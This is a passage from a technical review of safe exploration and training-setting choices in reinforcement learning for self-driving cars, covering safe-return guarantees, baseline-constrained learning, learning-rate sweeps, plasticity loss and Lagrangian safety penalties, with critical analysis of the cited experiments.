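A single return policy has to work despite uncertainty about the environment. Suppose a car can enter a tunnel with two exits, one of which leads to a dead end where it can't turn round, and it has no information about which. A way back certainly exists, but any plan for finding it has only a 50% chance of success, so a safety level of 0.98 would keep the car out of the tunnel.

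Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether such a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases in a reasonable time. They therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. In their terrain experiments, this condition was about twice as strict as necessary.

They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring an area of Mars 2 kilometres by 1 kilometre. Over 15,000 steps, they measured how much each explorer reduced its uncertainty about the terrain:

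| Safety level | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0 (unrestricted) | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unrestricted explorer learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the safe explorers, those that accepted more risk learned more. This is only one map, but it illustrates why neither unrestricted exploration nor extreme caution works when mistakes are permanent.

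The highest level in the table still allows a 2% chance of being unable to return, which is far too high for a car. The limit also applies separately each time the rover replans, so the risk can build up. If 50 stages each carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of completing all of them would be 36%. The definition of safety is also incomplete for traffic, because a car that injures a cyclist and then drives home still counts as having returned safely. A developer would have to count any such injury as a failure to return.

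### Expanding a known safe region

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, start with a small set of situations that are known to be safe and extend it outwards. They assume that safety varies smoothly, so a measurement in one situation also limits how dangerous nearby situations can be. In their theory, the learner may treat a new situation as safe if

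l − Ld ≥ h

where l is a cautious estimate of safety in a situation that it already knows, d is the distance between the two situations, L is the fastest rate at which safety can change, and h is the minimum the developer will accept.

For example, suppose safety is measured by a car's spare grip in a bend. The car has driven the bend at 10 metres per second with, at high confidence, at least 3 units of grip to spare. The developer requires at least 1 unit, and spare grip falls by at most 0.8 units for each extra metre per second, so the car may try any speed up to 12.5 metres per second. If measurements there show more grip than assumed, it can go faster next time. The method also requires the new situation to be reachable and to have a safe route back.

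Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their method explores everything it can safely reach, to within a chosen accuracy. In a simulated area of Mars measuring 120 by 70 metres, it covered more than 80% of the safely reachable ground without taking an unsafe action, while random exploration eventually attempted one. A version of the method that ignored whether it could return got stuck quickly.

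However, Turchetta and colleagues didn't run the simulation with the safety margins from the proof. The estimates are intervals of ±√β standard deviations, and they set β to 2. After 525 measurements, the formula in the proof gives a β of more than 200,000 for a 5% chance of failure, which makes the intervals more than 300 times as wide. With margins that wide, an explorer would hardly leave its starting point. They say they chose the smaller value to show that less conservative settings can be safe in practice. That is a reasonable aim for an experiment, but a developer still has to choose between the proof's safety guarantee and a usable explorer.

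### Staying above a baseline

A third approach requires the learner to perform nearly as well as an existing policy, the baseline. Wu and colleagues study the simplest case, in which choices have no effect on later situations. Their example is a company that wants to try new web pages but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. It has to experiment to find a better page, but experimenting may lose too much money. Their method therefore waits to experiment until it has built up enough revenue to cover the possible loss.

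Suppose each drive gets a score from 0 to 1, and the baseline averages 0.8. If the developer accepts a loss of 10%, the car only has to average 0.72, so each baseline drive exceeds the requirement by an average of 0.08. A trial that might score 0 could fall 0.72 short, so it takes nine baseline drives to offset one such trial. As evidence builds up that the alternative scores well, each trial needs fewer baseline drives to offset it. Wu and colleagues prove that this approach adds a limited amount to the regret and that no algorithm can avoid some increase.

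The guarantee concerns average scores, which is a serious weakness for safety. If a crash scores 0, the rule permits one drive in ten to end in a crash as long as the others match the baseline, but if a crash scores −1,000, the rule permits only about one crash for every 12,500 baseline drives. So the number of crashes the guarantee permits depends on a penalty the developer made up.

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to problems in which actions have lasting effects. Switching back to the baseline doesn't always help in these problems, because exploration can leave the learner in a situation the baseline would never have reached, such as a car at the edge of a wet bend. The learner therefore predicts how well a new policy will do before trying it. In a simulated stock-control problem, this method never broke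 its limit, while an ordinary learner often did early on.

Their main proof assumes that the baseline's performance is known and that the environment is ergodic. Moldovan and Abbeel reject the ergodicity assumption for physical systems. The regret bound depends on the longest average time any policy would take to get from one state to another, and that time is infinite for a wrecked car. A version for separate drives that each start afresh doesn't need ergodicity, but it assumes that a crashed car is replaced at no cost.

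The budget also covers all drives together, so a long run of good drives can pay for a very bad one. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, require the expected reward to stay above a limit on every drive. Their method mixes the baseline with a more adventurous policy and adjusts the proportions as it learns. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the extra regret is

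H³SAΔ / κ²

where H is the number of decisions per drive, S the number of situations, A the number of actions, Δ the baseline's shortfall from the best policy, and κ the loss that the developer accepts. Take 100 decisions, 1,000 situations and three actions, with Δ and κ both at 10 out of a possible 100 points per drive. The bound is then 300 million points, or the maximum score from 3 million drives. The true cost may be far lower. But halving the accepted loss quadruples the bound, and even this stricter rule limits only the expected result of a drive.

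### Prior knowledge, and whether it holds in traffic

No algorithm can avoid the need for prior knowledge. If two junctions look the same to a car's sensors, but braking late is harmless at one and fatal at the other, a learner that knows nothing else can find out which is which only by braking late. García and Fernández argue against random exploration in dangerous tasks for this reason, since the learner would have to visit a dangerous situation before it could recognise it as dangerous.

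Newer methods make better use of prior knowledge but still need it. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts with a cautious policy, which can come from a simulator or recorded data. The learner explores until the harm so far plus a pessimistic forecast of future harm would exceed a limit, and then the cautious policy takes over. For example, if the limit is 1.0 and the harm so far is 0.3, the learner can continue when the forecast is 0.5 but not when it is 0.8. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode satisfies the limit on expected harm, and they tested the method on standard benchmarks and on hardware. The proof requires a cautious policy that is already safe, known limits on how abruptly the environment can change, and random disturbances that follow the same distribution in every situation.

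A safe starting policy is the easiest of these to obtain, because a developer can often use an existing controller that keeps long distances and brakes early. Proving that it is safe is much harder. To show with 95% confidence that it crashes less than once in a million hours, the developer needs about 3 million hours of driving without a crash. Garcelon and colleagues can reasonably assume that a company knows the average performance of a policy it already uses, but that average is a poor guide to how often rare crashes happen. A rover that is unsure can stand still while it works out a route, but a car can't always fall back on stopping, because stopping in a motorway lane creates a new danger.

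Some physical quantities vary smoothly over part of their range. Spare grip falls gradually with speed on a uniform dry road, which is why the example of the bend works, but grip can vanish within a metre at a patch of ice. The distance to the nearest pedestrian changes abruptly when someone steps out from behind a van, and measurements taken a moment earlier cannot be used to bound the danger.

Engineers have good models of how a car responds to steering and braking, but not of how other people will respond to the car. Turchetta and colleagues assume that the learner knows exactly where each action leads. Wendl and colleagues allow for random disturbances, but whether another driver yields depends on what the car does and how that driver interprets it. Traffic also moves, unlike a crater, so the gap that an overtaking car needs to return to its lane may fill while the car is still alongside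 the lorry.

The assumptions come closest to holding on an empty test track with a known surface, wide run-off areas and a safety driver. Moldovan and Abbeel mention that someone learning to drive on snow might first go slowly to a wide open space. A car can learn about skids and late braking there, but it has to learn how other drivers react from simulation, recordings or the road itself.

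## Simulator experiments on learning rate and joint tuning

The provable limits on update size are too small for practical use, so developers usually choose a learning rate by trying several in a simulator. The lowest rate isn't always the safest. For a simulated car drifting through a corner, the lowest rate caused most training runs to fail.

### Four learning rates for a drifting car

Hoshino, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Drifting Based on Maximal Safety Probability Learning*, trained a controller to drift a car through a corner of a simulated racing circuit. The car entered at 30 metres per second, already sliding at an angle of 20 to 25 degrees, and had to stay within 8 metres of the centre line. The controller received a reward of 1 if the car was still within that limit after a set time, and 0 otherwise. An average reward of 0.9 therefore means the car stayed within the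 limit in 90% of drives, so the reward directly measures safety in this experiment.

They compared four learning rates between 0.0002 and 0.00002, with eight training runs at each. The car began to improve sooner at the higher rates, but its final reward rose as the rate fell from 0.0002 to 0.00005. At 0.00002, the reward dropped to zero in six of the eight runs. A developer who had stopped at 0.00005 might have wrongly concluded that lower rates are always safer.

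Hoshino and colleagues don't explain the failures. One possible reason is that the reward fell at the start of training and took until later to recover at lower learning rates. A car almost never earns a reward if it keeps leaving the track, so it has little to learn from. At a low learning rate, the car may reach that point before it learns to control the slide.

Eight runs are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. With six failures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 97%. The reward also dropped to zero in a few of the runs at 0.00005, the best learning rate. If two runs failed there, a difference at least as large as two failures versus six would occur by chance about 13% of the time, even if both learning rates were equally reliable. Hoshino and colleagues left the failed runs at 0.00005 out of their plot, which makes that learning rate look better than it was.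 If six runs reached a reward of 0.9 and two fell to zero, the plot would show 0.9, but the average over all eight would be 0.68.

The right rate also seems to depend on the task. For ordinary cornering at 5 to 15 metres per second, Hoshino and colleagues used a network of the same shape with a learning rate of 0.0005, ten times the best rate for drifting. This rate worked, and the average over ten runs settled after about 20,000 episodes. They report no other rates for that task, so it may not be the best one.

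Hoshino and colleagues discarded the failed runs and kept the best controller. This is possible in a simulator, but not for a car that learns online, because the car has only one run.

### Do the settings interact?

The drifting study varied only the learning rate. Shehata, Moness and Mostafa (2025) varied many settings at once in *Hyperparameter Sensitivity Analysis of Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving Environments*. They used CommonRoad-RL, a benchmark for motion planning, with highD, a collection of 16.5 hours of recorded highway traffic. They tested soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which discourages large policy changes by ignoring any gain from changing an action's probability by more than a set fraction, the clip range. For each algorithm, they drew 500 random combinations of settings and trained each for 100,000 steps, or about 67 minutes of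 driving.

They analysed the results with functional analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores among the settings. It first fits a model that predicts the score from the settings. To isolate the learning rate, it averages the predictions over all values of the other settings and measures how much that average changes with the learning rate. Variation that single settings don't explain counts as interaction, meaning it depends on particular combinations of settings.

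For example, suppose two settings produce these scores:

| | Low epsilon | High epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 0 | 10 |
| High learning rate | 10 | 0 |

Every row and column averages 5, so neither setting has an effect by itself and interaction accounts for 100% of the variation. Advice to use a low learning rate would help here only if it also specified epsilon. If a high learning rate instead added 10 points at both epsilon values, interaction would account for none of the variation.

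Shehata and colleagues found that individual settings explained 8.8% of the variation for PPO and 11.8% for SAC, and that interactions between settings explained the rest. The learning rate alone had a minor effect for PPO and a moderate one for SAC. They conclude that developers of driving systems should tune settings jointly.

That advice is sensible, but the experiment is too noisy to support such high figures. Each combination's outcome was the best score among ten checkpoints, and each checkpoint's score was the average of only five test drives. A drive scored 50 for reaching the goal, −50 for a collision, −20 for leaving the road and −10 for running out of time. A policy that reaches the goal half the time and crashes the other half has a true average of 0, but its five-drive averages would have a standard deviation of 22, and the best of ten would average about 33. This noise is as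 large as much of the variation the study tries to explain, since the interquartile range of the SAC scores was between 20.5 and 38 points wide, depending on the seed.

The model that predicts the scores can fit such noise as patterns involving several settings, and functional analysis of variance then counts those patterns as interaction. To separate noise from real interaction, a researcher would have to train each combination of settings with several seeds and test each policy on many more drives.

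The range of learning rates is another problem. Shehata and colleagues drew rates from 0.00001 to 1 on a logarithmic scale, so about 40% of the runs had a rate above 0.01, which is usually too high for a neural network. If no policy can learn at such a rate, the other settings matter only at lower rates. That counts as an interaction between the learning rate and the other settings, but it doesn't help a developer who would never try a rate of 1. Including such high rates should also have given the learning rate a large effect of its own, so the minor effect for PPO suggests that the scores were a poor measure of how much the policies had learned.

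The PPO scores also don't match the stated rewards. An average of five scores from that list is always an even number, but the study's lowest PPO scores are between about −7.7 and −9.2. The software may have rescaled the rewards. If so, the narrow spread of PPO's scores doesn't support the study's suggestion that PPO could be more robust than SAC. The study also appeared at a minor conference and treats the car as a point mass, which can't skid. It gives developers a reason to test for interactions, but its percentages are unreliable.

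### What other tuning studies found

*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023), an earlier study of simpler tasks, found the opposite. It tested several algorithms on problems such as swinging up a pendulum and making simulated robots walk, and the settings barely interacted. However, it looked for interactions in detail on only two simple tasks, so the result doesn't rule out strong interactions in driving. One or two settings accounted for most of the differences on each task, but the most important setting varied by task. For PPO, it was the learning rate on one task and the clip range on another.

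In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) measured sensitivity as the average performance lost by using the same settings for every task instead of tuning for each one. For example, if separate tuning scores 0.9 on each of two tasks and the best shared settings score 0.9 and 0.5, the average falls from 0.9 to 0.7, so the sensitivity is 0.2. They ran PPO and several variants more than 4.3 million times on five simulated robots, with 200 runs for each of 625 combinations of settings. The variants that rescale the advantages driving each update scored higher after tuning but were also more sensitive to it, although rescaling might be expected to make a learning rate easier to choose.

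No single set of values came close to being best on all five robots, even though the robots were fairly similar. That counts against a universal default, whether cautious or bold. Adkins and colleagues excluded any combination that diverged in more than 10% of runs and scored the rest by averaging only the runs that didn't diverge. This makes sense when comparing performance, but a combination could diverge in one run out of ten and still score well.

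*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that the learning rate was the most influential setting for every algorithm on 54 Atari games. On 57 continuous-control tasks, which are more like steering, the most influential setting depended on the algorithm. For Conservative Q-Learning, it was a threshold in the term that makes the value estimates pessimistic. A developer who tuned only the learning rate could therefore miss the most influential setting.

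*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested seven safe-learning methods on simulated robots with a limit on constraint cost. On a block-pushing task, lowering PPO's clip range from 0.3 to 0.1, a more cautious setting that limits each update more tightly, raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81. For three of the seven methods, the cost stayed close to the limit across most combinations of settings while the reward varied widely. With an explicit cost limit, poor tuning may therefore harm performance more than safety, although the limit applies only to average cost.

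### Seeds and lucky settings

Two training runs with identical settings can produce very different policies, because the seed changes the network's initial parameters and the random actions it takes. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method with 20 seeds and measured how the uncertainty of its average score shrank as they added runs. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, so the three-seed interval was narrower than the 20-seed interval and greatly understated the uncertainty.

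This matters most when comparing similar learning rates. *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) compared rates of 0.0001 and 0.00003 for a controller that chooses drug doses in simulated clinical trials. Training took longer to level off at the lower rate, but results varied too much between seeds to show which rate was better. At the higher rate, the share of trials in which the controller selected the correct dose ranged from 53.8% to 58.1% across five seeds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises an analysis of Atari games by Agarwal and colleagues, which found that comparing average scores from five runs per task can make a useless change look like an improvement more than half the time.

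Training length also affects comparisons. *SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, changed one PPO setting at a time in a simulated computer network and trained 20 agents with each version. With an alternative learning rate, scores were still rising when training ended at 2.5 million steps. Comparing learning rates after a fixed number of steps therefore partly selects for fast learning.

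Tuning also adds bias, because it favours settings that scored well by luck. Suppose a developer tries 100 combinations that are all equally good, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The winner will look about 25 points better than it is. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that cross-validation, the usual remedy in machine learning, doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning in any obvious way.

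Eimer and colleagues measured this bias on Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm that has to swing upwards, using scores where lower is better. An automatic tuner found settings that averaged 71 on the seed used for tuning but 341 on new seeds. Using more tuning seeds helped some methods but not others. With three tuning seeds, a simple random search scored 88 in tuning and 99 on new seeds. The first tuner's settings got worse on new seeds as it used more tuning seeds.

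One recommendation is to tune on one set of seeds and test on another, with both sets fixed in advance. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows this practice. The same rule should apply to roads and traffic when the agent drives a car. If a developer tries 100 learning rates and keeps the one with the fewest crashes on the test roads, those roads have become part of the tuning, and a fair estimate of the crash rate requires new ones.

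### Average reward and collisions

Even a perfectly measured reward can favour the wrong policy. Under the reward that Shehata and colleagues used, compare two policies:

| | Reaches goal | Runs out of time | Crashes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 99% | 0% | 1% | 49.0 |
| Policy B | 96.9% | 3% | 0.1% | 48.1 |

A developer who tunes for reward will choose policy A, which crashes ten times as often. Five test drives probably wouldn't reveal the problem, since policy A has a 95% chance of completing all five without a crash. It takes about 300 crash-free drives to show with 95% confidence that a policy crashes in fewer than 1% of drives.

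In *Learn 2 Rage*, Mares, Podgorski and Reid (2024) describe training a car with SAC for a simulated racing competition in 2022. They added penalties for abrupt steering and for taking too long on a section of track. After about 20 evaluations, the car consistently earned a positive reward, but it never completed the track without a safety infraction. They won the competition with a different design, which used a neural network to recognise the road and hand-written rules to steer and control the speed.

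In 24 tests by Tomilin and colleagues, one method earned the highest reward among those within the cost limit 8 times, more often than any other, but it stayed within the limit in only 71% of the tests. Another method stayed within the limit in 96% of the tests but came first only twice. A developer choosing a learning rate for a car should therefore count collisions separately from the reward, and compare rewards only among policies that crash rarely enough.

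### Collapse and loss of plasticity in long training

A short tuning run can miss failures that appear later. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a simulated ant-like robot to move forwards. Its average performance over 30 runs improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every episode, although its environment hadn't changed.

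They attribute the failure to loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn. Most of the network's units became inactive and its parameters kept growing. When they changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps, the robot did well until the first change but then adapted worse each time. A car that kept learning as it drove would face the same problem whenever the weather changed.

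A lower learning rate may not prevent this. Dohare and colleagues tested a range of rates on a long series of image-recognition tasks, each with a new pair of objects to tell apart. Networks classified up to 88% of images correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, networks at every rate tested had lost much of their ability to learn, and did little better than a simple linear model, or worse. The rate affected when the decline began. The robot's network deteriorated in a similar way, although image recognition is a different problem from control.

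Sudden collapse can also happen when updates are much larger than the learning rate. Most deep-learning systems use an optimizer called Adam, which divides an average of recent gradients by an estimate of their typical size. With the usual settings, the average covers roughly the last 10 updates and the estimate roughly the last 1,000. If gradients stay near zero for a long time and then jump to a steady higher level, the updates grow to about 6.6 times the learning rate within a dozen steps. Lowering the learning rate makes these updates smaller but leaves the factor of 6.6 unchanged.

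Giving both averages the same memory prevents this, because an update then can't exceed the learning rate. *Adam on Local Time* (2024) describes this remedy and another, resetting Adam's averages and step counter during training. In the ant experiment, retuning Adam made the failure less severe but didn't stop the decline. Equal memory helped even less with a simulated racing car in *Self-Driving Car Racing* (2024). With an ordinary version of PPO, the car drove well until about 600,000 steps and then suddenly became unstable. With equal memory, it learned faster but also collapsed quickly.

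PPO's clip range isn't a reliable defence either. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) found that clipping stops working when the network's internal representations of different situations deteriorate, and that the policy can't recover from the resulting collapse. For example, if a driving network can barely distinguish bends from straights, correcting its steering on bends also changes its steering on straights.

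Dohare and colleagues had more success with L2 regularization, a penalty that keeps the parameters small. It largely preserved the robot's ability to adapt, but the parameters became too small for the policy to settle on good behaviour. Their best results came from adding continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. These resets are harmless in a simulator, but on a car that learns online, each one is another untested change to the policy, although a small one if the units really were of little use.

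*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the same decline in two methods that learn only a critic, and reduced it by changing the function each unit computes. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes loss of plasticity, which usually causes a slow drop in performance on its own, from a sudden, catastrophic instability in the critic's value estimates. Noisy observations make the instability more likely. Engineers could watch for unusually high value estimates as a warning of sudden collapse, but to detect the slower decline they would need to test repeatedly how well the policy adapts. Freezing the policy before either failure begins avoids both.

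### When conditions change faster than the controller can adapt

A car that learns online is at risk while it is still adapting to new conditions. A low learning rate prolongs that period, and a high one makes the policy noisier. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes that the car drive more carefully whenever it expects conditions to change faster than it can learn. The test is a ratio:

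ρ = A / C

Here A is the predicted change in driving conditions over a short period, and C is a change the learner has previously recovered from in time. Both come from a network that summarises recent driving as a set of numbers. If ρ is above 1, the system lowers its risk limit for any action by an amount proportional to ρ − 1. For example, with a normal limit of 0.30, a multiplier of 0.2 and a ρ of 1.5, the limit falls to 0.20. A safety filter replaces any action above the limit. The system can also subtract a penalty for risky actions from the reward, but it doesn't change the learning rate.

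Tomashevskiy tested the method on a simulated car merging onto a highway, with ten seeds and 20,000 training steps. The traffic switched between regimes that differed in density, speed, aggressiveness and sensor noise. The table gives the percentage of steps that were unsafe, including those in which the car was merely too close to another vehicle:

| Method | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000-step period | 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a switch |
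|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 6.90 | 8.40 | 6.98 |
| Reward penalty only | 5.60 | 4.15 | 5.98 |
| Filter only | 5.10 | 3.35 | 3.08 |
| Both | 4.40 | 5.35 | 4.02 |

The combined method did best just after a switch, but its lead over the filter alone was well within the margin of error. The filter alone did better on the other two measures.

The experiment is a poor test of recovery from a change, because the traffic had a 50% chance of switching at every step. The first 1,000 steps after one switch therefore contained about 500 more, and no learner could adapt to each of them. The ordinary learner's rates in the early and late periods are almost identical, as expected if both measured its average safety. Tomashevskiy also tested less frequent switching, down to one step in 100 on average. The method still had fewer violations than the ordinary learner, though the size of the reduction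 varied. Tomashevskiy does not fully report how well the cars merged, so some of the improvement may come from cars merging less often.

The ratio also depends on C staying accurate. Tomashevskiy estimates C from past recoveries and says it isn't a complete measure of plasticity. If the network has since lost some of its ability to learn, C will be too high, and the car will drive normally through changes it can no longer adapt to in time.

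## Simulator experiments on how fast the safety penalty adapts

A developer who subtracts a fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward has to guess how large it should be. With too small a penalty, a simulated car keeps cutting corners, and with too large a one it may hardly move. In constrained training, the developer instead sets a limit on unsafe behaviour, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty until the policy stays within that limit. The speed of this adjustment is another learning rate. Setting it low is risky because a penalty that starts too small then grows slowly, and the policy keeps breaking the limit until the penalty is large enough.

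### The price of an unsafe step

The aim is to maximise reward while keeping the constraint cost, such as the number of steps per drive outside the lane, at or below the limit. The algorithm trains the policy on the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier, the price of one unit of cost. At a price of 2, an extra step outside the lane is worthwhile only if it earns more than 2 points of reward. After each batch of drives, the algorithm updates the price:

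new λ = max(0, λ + η(cost − limit))

Here η is the multiplier's learning rate. The price rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

Suppose the limit is 25 steps outside the lane per drive, the policy averages 45, and it won't change its behaviour until the penalty reaches 2. If the penalty starts at zero and η is 0.01, each update adds 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, so the penalty takes ten updates to reach 2. With η at 0.1, it takes one. If each update averages 20 drives, the policy spends 4,000 extra steps outside the lane at the lower rate and 400 at the higher one.

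Under this rule, only excess cost can raise the penalty, so raising it from zero to p takes at least p/η units of excess cost, however the policy behaves. A developer can reduce that amount by starting with a higher penalty, but the policy may then be overly cautious early in training.

### Why the price overshoots

A real policy takes time to respond to a new penalty. Suppose each unit of penalty eventually lowers the cost by 10, but at each update the cost moves only a fifth of the way towards its eventual level. The correct penalty is still 2. With η at 0.1, the penalty reaches 2 after one update, but the cost has fallen only to 41, so the penalty keeps rising and peaks at 4.8. The cost drops to 15.5, the penalty falls too far in response, and the cost climbs back to 29.5.

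Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain these swings in terms of control engineering. The usual update adds up all past errors, which engineers call integral control. When the cost first returns to the limit, the price is at its peak, so the cost keeps falling. They add a proportional term, which responds to the current excess, and a derivative term, which responds to a recent rise in cost:

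λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × sum of past excess + K_D × recent rise)

K_I has the same role as η. In the example with the delayed response, a proportional term removes the second violation:

| Update rule | Total excess cost | Highest price | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.01 | 209 | 2.1 | 24.4 |
| η = 0.1 | 73 | 4.8 | 15.5 |
| η = 0.1 and K_P = 0.3 | 35 | 8.0 | 22.0 |

The higher rate overshoots, but it still leads to only about a third as much excess cost as the lower rate. It also causes a period of timid driving, when the cost is far below what the developer would accept. With the proportional term, the penalty jumps to 8 at the first update but falls to 2.1 by the fifth.

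For a policy with a single parameter x, the analysis by Stooke and colleagues reduces to

x″ + (a + βs²)x′ + ηsg = 0

where g is the excess cost, s is how fast the cost changes with x, a is the curvature of the training objective, and β is the strength of the proportional term. A weight on a spring follows the same kind of equation, with the bracket as the friction. Since s² can't be negative, a proportional term never reduces the friction.

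The example is heavily damped, so the cost hardly oscillates at the lower rate. With almost no damping, the equation implies that, for a given initial error in the penalty, the height and duration of the cost swings are both proportional to 1/√η. A tenfold increase in the rate therefore makes the swings about three times smaller and shorter.

### Robots in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues found this second pattern in Safety Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots must reach goals while avoiding hazards. They used four tasks, with robots ranging from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. The cost limits ranged from 25 to 200 per episode of 1,000 steps, and they did four training runs at each multiplier rate. As the rate increased, the swings in cost became shorter and smaller and eventually disappeared.

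But the highest rates also reduced the reward. On one task for the four-legged robot, a rate of 0.1 made the safety penalty jump between extremes, so some updates trained the policy almost entirely on reward and others almost entirely on cost. A rate of 0.001 with a proportional term kept the penalty fairly steady, damped most of the swings in cost and preserved the reward. The proportional term reduced the total excess cost on all four tasks at rates below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated. Adding a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on one of the harder tasks.

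They also showed that a multiplier rate can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the reward. If a developer multiplies all rewards by 10, the multiplier must be ten times higher to have the same effect. In the first example, with a rate of 0.01, the policy would then accumulate 2,000 units of excess cost instead of 200. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost part of each policy update to match the reward part, which made training nearly identical for rewards that differed by a factor of 100.

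These were the best results on Safety Gym in 2020, but a later comparison is less favourable. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) tested the method on nine tasks from the successor benchmark, with five seeds each. On a task in which a simulated car has to reach goals, the method earned a reward of 6.2, compared with 27.7 for an ordinary multiplier, which slightly exceeded the cost limit. It also did much worse on the other three navigation tasks. It did better on a one-legged hopping robot with a speed limit, earning 1,579 compared with 607. The results may vary because the three K values suit only some tasks, in which case developers still have to tune them for each one.

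### A sweep on a driving benchmark

*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) varied the multiplier's learning rate in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The car earned rewards for reaching markers along its route, and each step on which it hit something or left the road counted as one violation. The training method, feasible actor-critic, uses a neural network to set a separate multiplier for each situation.

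Raising the learning rate of the penalty multipliers made them oscillate and could sharply reduce performance. A single multiplier had the same problem on a speed-limit task, though to a lesser degree. The paper therefore recommends a multiplier learning rate far below the policy's, and its main experiments used 0.00001 for the multiplier and 0.0003 for the policy.

This does not necessarily contradict the argument against low rates, because the speed of adaptation also depends on the number of updates. Algorithms of this type usually update at every simulated step. Over 20,000 steps, a rate of 0.00001 changes a single multiplier by 0.2 times the average excess. Belouadah and colleagues list a rate of 0.035 for their ordinary multiplier but update it only once every 20,000 steps. The comparison is rough because the two studies measure excess cost differently, but the rate that is 3,500 times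 lower may adapt the multiplier just as fast. A network that sets many multipliers also has more reason to learn slowly, because one bad update can change the multiplier in every situation.

With the low rate, constrained training did make the simulated car safer. The table gives averages over five seeds:

| Method | Unsafe steps in training | Unsafe steps in final tests | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
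| No constraint | 6.2% | 3.8% | 0.80 |
| Single multiplier | 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.74 |
| Price for each situation | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.69 |

Even the safest of these policies would be far too dangerous to use on a road. At ten decisions a second, making 0.7% of steps unsafe means about one unsafe step every 15 seconds.

An ordinary multiplier works badly if a developer responds by setting the limit to zero. The cost can't be negative, so the multiplier can fall by at most η times the limit in one update. With a limit of zero, it can never fall, and a few unlucky drives early in training raise it permanently. Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried a zero limit on three methods, two of which use a multiplier, in a task that involves balancing a pole on a cart. None learned to do the task well, and all still had costs above zero. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of working out which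 actions in a long episode caused the cost. In the two methods with a multiplier, its inability to fall may have contributed.

Their own method uses a fixed penalty weight of 5 instead of a learned one, and then corrects individual actions (see "Simulator experiments on exploration and safety filters"). The penalty applies only when the predicted cost exceeds the limit. The results hardly depended on the weight as long as it was high enough, but if it was too low, the cost could stay above the limit. A developer can therefore err on the high side when setting the weight, which isn't true of a multiplier's learning rate.

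### Faster corrections and new settings

The method that Belouadah and colleagues propose, constraint-sensitive policy optimization (CSPO), keeps the ordinary multiplier and adds a temporary surcharge whenever the policy breaks the limit:

effective price = λ + α × excess / ‖∇g‖²

Here ‖∇g‖ measures how strongly the cost responds to changes in the policy's parameters, and α is a new setting between 0 and 1. With an excess of 20 and an α of 0.3, the surcharge is 1.5 if ‖∇g‖ is 2, but 0.375 if it is 4. The surcharge is smaller where the cost responds strongly because a small correction is enough there and a large one might overshoot. The surcharge disappears once the cost is back within the limit, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

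They compared CSPO with PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with an ordinary multiplier, over 10 million steps of training per run. The limit was 25 on every task. An epoch is 20,000 steps, and the table covers five of the nine tasks:

| Task | Epochs to return within the limit: CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Violations: CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals | 3.1 | 7.1 | 66 | 112 |
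| Point robot, buttons | 3.7 | 5.1 | 104 | 83 |
| Car, buttons | 4.5 | 11.8 | 116 | 214 |
| Ant, speed limit | 5.2 | 14.0 | 123 | 122 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 2.3 | 20.7 | 13 | 83 |

CSPO recovered faster on all nine tasks but had fewer violations on only seven. Faster recovery shortens each violation but doesn't necessarily prevent the next one, especially if the policy stays close to the limit to earn more reward.

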